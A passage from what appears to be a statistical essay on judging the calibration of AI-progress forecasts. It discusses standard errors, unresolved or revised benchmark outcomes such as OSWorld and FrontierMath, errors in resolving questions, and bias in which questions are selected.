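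The long-run variance doesn't carry over directly to AI questions, which don't form one regular sequence, but each series can still be treated as a block. With standard errors computed this way, the tournament's average benchmark PIT of 0.63 is 1.9 standard errors above 0.5, compared with 2.3 if the questions were independent. The average of 0.23 for paper counts is 3.9 standard errors below 0.5 instead of 6. The evidence that forecasters expected too many papers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they expected too little benchmark progress, though it comes from six fields in the same two years of machine learning research. Using whole years as blocks would be safer but would leave very few blocks to resample.

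### Missing and blurred outcomes

By June 2023, 42 of the tournament's 111 questions had not resolved unambiguously. Some weren't due yet, which is harmless if the analyst chose the cutoff date without looking at the results. But questions that are hard to resolve may differ from the rest. The 80% intervals contained 68% of the 69 known outcomes. Coverage for the full set could be anywhere from 42%, if the intervals missed all 42 remaining outcomes, to 80%, if they contained them all. The realistic range is surely narrower, but the resolved questions don't show by how much. The overdue Metaculus questions that nobody settled create a similar uncertainty.

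A missing outcome is more worrying when the company being forecast causes the gap. The AI Digest survey asked whether four risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models would rise. Three did, and the median forecasts had given those increases probabilities of 60, 30 and 65%, for an average Brier score of 0.26. The median forecast for the fourth, persuasion, was 40%, but OpenAI deleted that category in April 2025. The average score would be 0.28 if the persuasion level had also risen and 0.23 if it hadn't. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so whether the median forecasts did better or worse than that depends on the missing outcome.

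The other available outcomes depend on who measured them and when, as with Epoch AI's correction to the OSWorld result. Suppose someone forecast a bell curve with a median of 60% and an 80% interval from 50% to 70%.

| Recorded best score | PIT | Inside the 80% interval? |
|---|---|---|
| 66.3% (first version) | 0.79 | Yes |
| 72.6% (corrected) | 0.95 | No |

The assessment of the forecast changes from slightly low to clearly wrong without any change in what AI could do in 2025. Even the corrected score comes from a slightly different test than the one people forecast. The July update changed most of OSWorld's tasks, its makers have since revised a tenth of the instructions, and a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web.

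For FrontierMath, the survey's starting score of about 24% for o3 came from OpenAI. The outcome of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose own best result for o3 was 18.7%. The change of scorer therefore hid some of the growth between January and December, and a forecaster who correctly predicted what OpenAI would report could have seemed too optimistic.

Recorded outcomes can also be too low because nobody tested the best model. The RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, in which case the median forecast of 1.1 was an underestimate. Missing tests can only lower the recorded maximum, so they make forecasters look more optimistic than they were.

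Errors in recording yes-or-no outcomes distort measured calibration most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 questions that AI agents had resolved, two had the wrong answer and two more should have been annulled. If 2% of answers are reversed at random, events with a true probability of 1% will appear to happen about 3% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would then look badly overconfident about unlikely events.

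People sometimes disagree about what a forecast said. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would say in December 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It changed the wording after critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, just as a candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

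The two readings of the 23% need different tests. If 70% of panelists choose the rapid scenario in 2030, a predicted vote share of 23% will have been 47 points too low, but it will have no PIT because the experts gave no range around it. If the 23% is instead read as the probability that the scenario would come true, it would get a Brier score of 0.59. The experts were asked to predict the vote share, so the Brier score would not be a fair test of their answers.

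### Which questions get asked

Survey writers usually choose benchmarks on which AI still does badly, because the others leave little to forecast. Zhu cites a study that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart. Leaving those out fills surveys with tests that have room for sudden jumps. The makers of a new benchmark may also select problems that current models fail, so slightly better models can score much higher than the first results suggest. Scores on FrontierMath jumped with o3 within about a month of the benchmark's release. Forecasters who do badly on such questions may still be calibrated about AI progress more generally.

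The opposite can happen with old benchmarks. The tournament included *Montezuma's Revenge* and WikiSQL, whose records didn't improve. A record improves only if someone keeps working on the benchmark, and researchers may lose interest long before AI reaches the maximum score.

A benchmark's maximum score can distort a calibration test. If an analyst represents a forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, the curve puts 7% of its probability above 100%. No outcome can then have a PIT above 0.93, and the forecaster will seem to have put too much probability on high scores. Some survey respondents made the same mistake by forecasting RE-Bench scores above the maximum, which works out at about 1.82.

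Collecting questions from the news creates another bias, since reporters write about events that happened far more often than events that didn't. Paleka and colleagues found that questions generated from news articles were often so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. They estimate that over 90% of the questions in one dataset are like this. An AI question set built from headlines about broken records would leave out most of the months in which little changed.

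Surprises also get more attention. With 40 unrelated and perfectly calibrated benchmark forecasts, there's a 55% chance that at least one outcome lands in the top 2% of its distribution, and people are likely to write about that one. MATH and MMLU produced the surprises in the first year of the Hypermind contest, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* later concentrated on those two as the most notable of the contest's four benchmarks. They probably were, but a test of calibration needs to include the other two as well.
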